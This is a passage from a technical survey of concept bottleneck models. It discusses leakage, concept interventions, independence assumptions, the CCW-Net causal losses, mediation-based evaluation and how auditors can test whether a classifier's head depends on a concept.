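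For example, suppose one concept fully determines the class, and the predictor gets that concept wrong on 10% of images, equally often in both directions. A residual unit is 1 on exactly those images, and the head reverses the concept score whenever the unit is 1, so every prediction is right. If someone then corrects the wrong scores but leaves the residual unit unchanged, the head reverses the corrected scores, and 10% of predictions become wrong. Both conditions hold exactly in this example. The residual adds nothing once the true concept is known, and the concept score still carries all the information it should.

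Training on fully corrected concepts would remove this fault, but people rarely check every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. Training for the fully corrected case made complete correction helpful on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose at some point above its value before any correction.

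They then added a penalty for every correction that increases the loss:

average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

The share of harmful orders, which counts any increase in loss, however small, fell to 51.4%, and class accuracy stayed at about 78%. The average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so most of the practical harm was gone.

These results support Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that a leaky model can respond well to corrections, although the original method alone is not enough. They are less useful for testing necessity, because both training methods replace predicted concepts with true values. A necessity test writes in a false value, such as "no stripes" for a striped zebra, and neither method directly trains the head to handle that.

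### Three kinds of independence

A standard bottleneck predicts each concept separately given the image:

p(c₁, …, c_K | image) = p(c₁ | image) × … × p(c_K | image).

If a blurred photograph gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, a hard bottleneck assigns 25% to an animal with both and 25% to one with neither, even if every animal has exactly one of the two. The head's average then includes its outputs for combinations that no animal has.

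The same assumption affects interventions, because overwriting one concept leaves the others unchanged. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) notes that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. If an auditor removes the black crown and keeps the black throat, the head may receive a combination absent from its training data. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even with a complete concept list and no residual.

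The last assumption is that no information bypasses the bottleneck. This can mean that the image adds no information about the true class once the true concepts are known, or that it has no further influence on the prediction once the values reaching the head are fixed. A hard bottleneck satisfies the second condition by design, even if an incomplete concept list makes the model less accurate. A soft bottleneck also satisfies it, but only when the fixed values are the full, unrounded scores. With a residual, the concept values alone no longer determine the prediction, and the residual may also encode the stripes.

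Several newer models drop the separate prediction of concepts. Havasi and colleagues predict concepts in a fixed order, each using the ones before it. Stochastic bottlenecks give the concept logits a joint normal distribution. Park's model assumes a number of hidden types, each with its own typical combination of concepts, and predicts a mixture:

p(c₁, …, c_K | image) = Σ p(type k | image) × p(c₁ | k, image) × … × p(c_K | k, image).

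When a person corrects one concept, the types that fit the correction gain weight, and the predictions for the other concepts change accordingly. On the bird photographs, this model identified 72.4% of species before any correction, compared with 67.5% for a soft bottleneck.

Such updating is useful for correcting mistakes but misleading in a test of necessity. Suppose two types are equally likely. In one, stripes and manes each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other 0.1. The probability of a mane is then 0.5. An auditor sets stripes to absent, which changes the weights of the types to 0.1 and 0.9 and lowers the probability of a mane to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the head uses only manes and predicts zebra when the probability of a mane is at least 0.4, the zebra label disappears, and the test wrongly indicates that the head needs stripes when it doesn't use them.

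The auditor overwrote the value to represent a change to the animal, but the model updated as if the new value were evidence about the animal. The auditor has to switch this updating off to test what the head requires.

Kalampalikis and colleagues let the designer draw the links between concepts. In their example of clothing photographs, changing "clothes" can alter "tops", which then affects the class. If the links match real causes, the change shows what would happen if the concept and its consequences changed together. But the links can also represent correlations, and Kalampalikis and colleagues do not claim that they are causal.

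### The Causal Concept Wrapper Network

An engineer can try to build causal effects into a network instead of testing for them after training. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* describes the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), published in November 2026, which keeps the encoder of a trained network fixed and adds a new concept layer and head. Each concept gets a vector whose length, between 0 and 1, shows how strongly the concept is present. The vector's direction can encode how the concept appears in that input. An absent concept is defined as a vector of zeros, which adds nothing to the head's output.

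Training starts with the usual errors on concepts and outputs, then adds causal losses. Let h(M) be the head's output for the full set of concept vectors M, h(0) its output with every vector at zero, and aⱼ the change from h(0) when only concept j is switched on. The three main losses average these squared differences over the training inputs:

necessity: Σ over absent j of ‖h(M with j made present) − h(M)‖²

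sufficiency: ‖h(0) + Σ over present j of aⱼ − correct output‖²

independence: ‖h(M) − h(0) − Σ over all j of aⱼ‖²

The sufficiency loss makes the contributions of the present concepts add up to the right answer, and the independence loss makes the separate contributions add up to the actual output. An optional loss stops one present concept from producing the whole answer by itself. The necessity loss uses a generative model to supply a plausible "present" vector for a concept the input lacks.

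This "necessity" requires only that absent concepts have no effect, whereas the earlier definitions concern concepts that are present. A head that ignored all concepts would have zero necessity loss, even though none of its predictions would need any concept.

The losses can also conflict. Suppose concepts A and B sometimes occur alone and sometimes together, and the generated vectors resemble real ones. The necessity loss penalizes any change when B is added to an input with A. The independence loss penalizes any departure from the sum of their separate contributions when an input has both. Avoiding both penalties requires B to contribute nothing and, by symmetry, A to contribute nothing too. The conflict disappears if the added concept never occurs together with those already present, as in both tasks used to test the losses, where climbing excludes diving and a left turn excludes a right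 turn.

The paper's evaluation uses mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes. The method compares similar inputs whose labels are the same except for one, such as climbing instead of diving. It switches the concept vectors from one input's values to the other's, one group at a time and in every possible order, and records how much each switch changes the output. The score is the share of this change that passes through concepts labelled present.

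In the flight task, a concept's share comes from comparisons in which its own label stays the same while another changes. The share therefore shows where influence flows but doesn't measure the effect of removing the concept.

| Task | With causal losses | Same design without them | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
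| Identifying birds | – | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The comparison model is an earlier wrapper with one number per concept for the first two tasks and a standard CBM for the birds. Its shares of 50.0% and 33.1% are what one would expect from evenly spread influence, since two of four flight concepts and one of three driving concepts are present at a time. Yet it predicted the concepts nearly as accurately as CCW-Net, which is good evidence that a model can predict concepts accurately without those concepts driving its output.

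Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its design rather than the causal losses. In the driving task, the losses added 2.3 percentage points, well within the uncertainty. On the same task, CCW-Net's squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, though both could complete the track.

The bird result involves no causal losses, and its test sets one concept at a time to "absent". In CCW-Net, an absent concept's vector is already close to zero, so setting it to zero can hardly change anything, and CCW-Net's high share is partly a result of this design. The standard CBM's result is more informative because 58.4% of the total change came from concepts labelled absent. Their scores should already have been near zero, so the head was responding either to small residual values, as a leaky head would, or to errors in the predictor.

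### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

CCW-Net replaces the original head, so the effects measured with it are those of the new head. The same is true of post-hoc bottlenecks, which turn a trained network into a CBM without retraining it from scratch. In the label-free version that Park describes, a language model generates the concepts, and a new layer on the frozen encoder learns to match CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits each image. A new linear head then predicts the class from these concept values.

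The weights of that head explain the surrogate, which is the encoder with its new layers, but not the original head. Suppose the original head uses only manes and the new one uses only stripes. The two agree on every image in dataset 1. Overwriting the stripes unit removes every zebra label from the surrogate's output, but it doesn't show whether the original head needs stripes.

If a clinic plans to replace the original model with the surrogate, the auditor should examine the surrogate's weights and interventions, and check for leakage and faulty concept predictors. If the original stays in use, the auditor has to test the original model's head by erasing the concept from that model's activations or editing its inputs.
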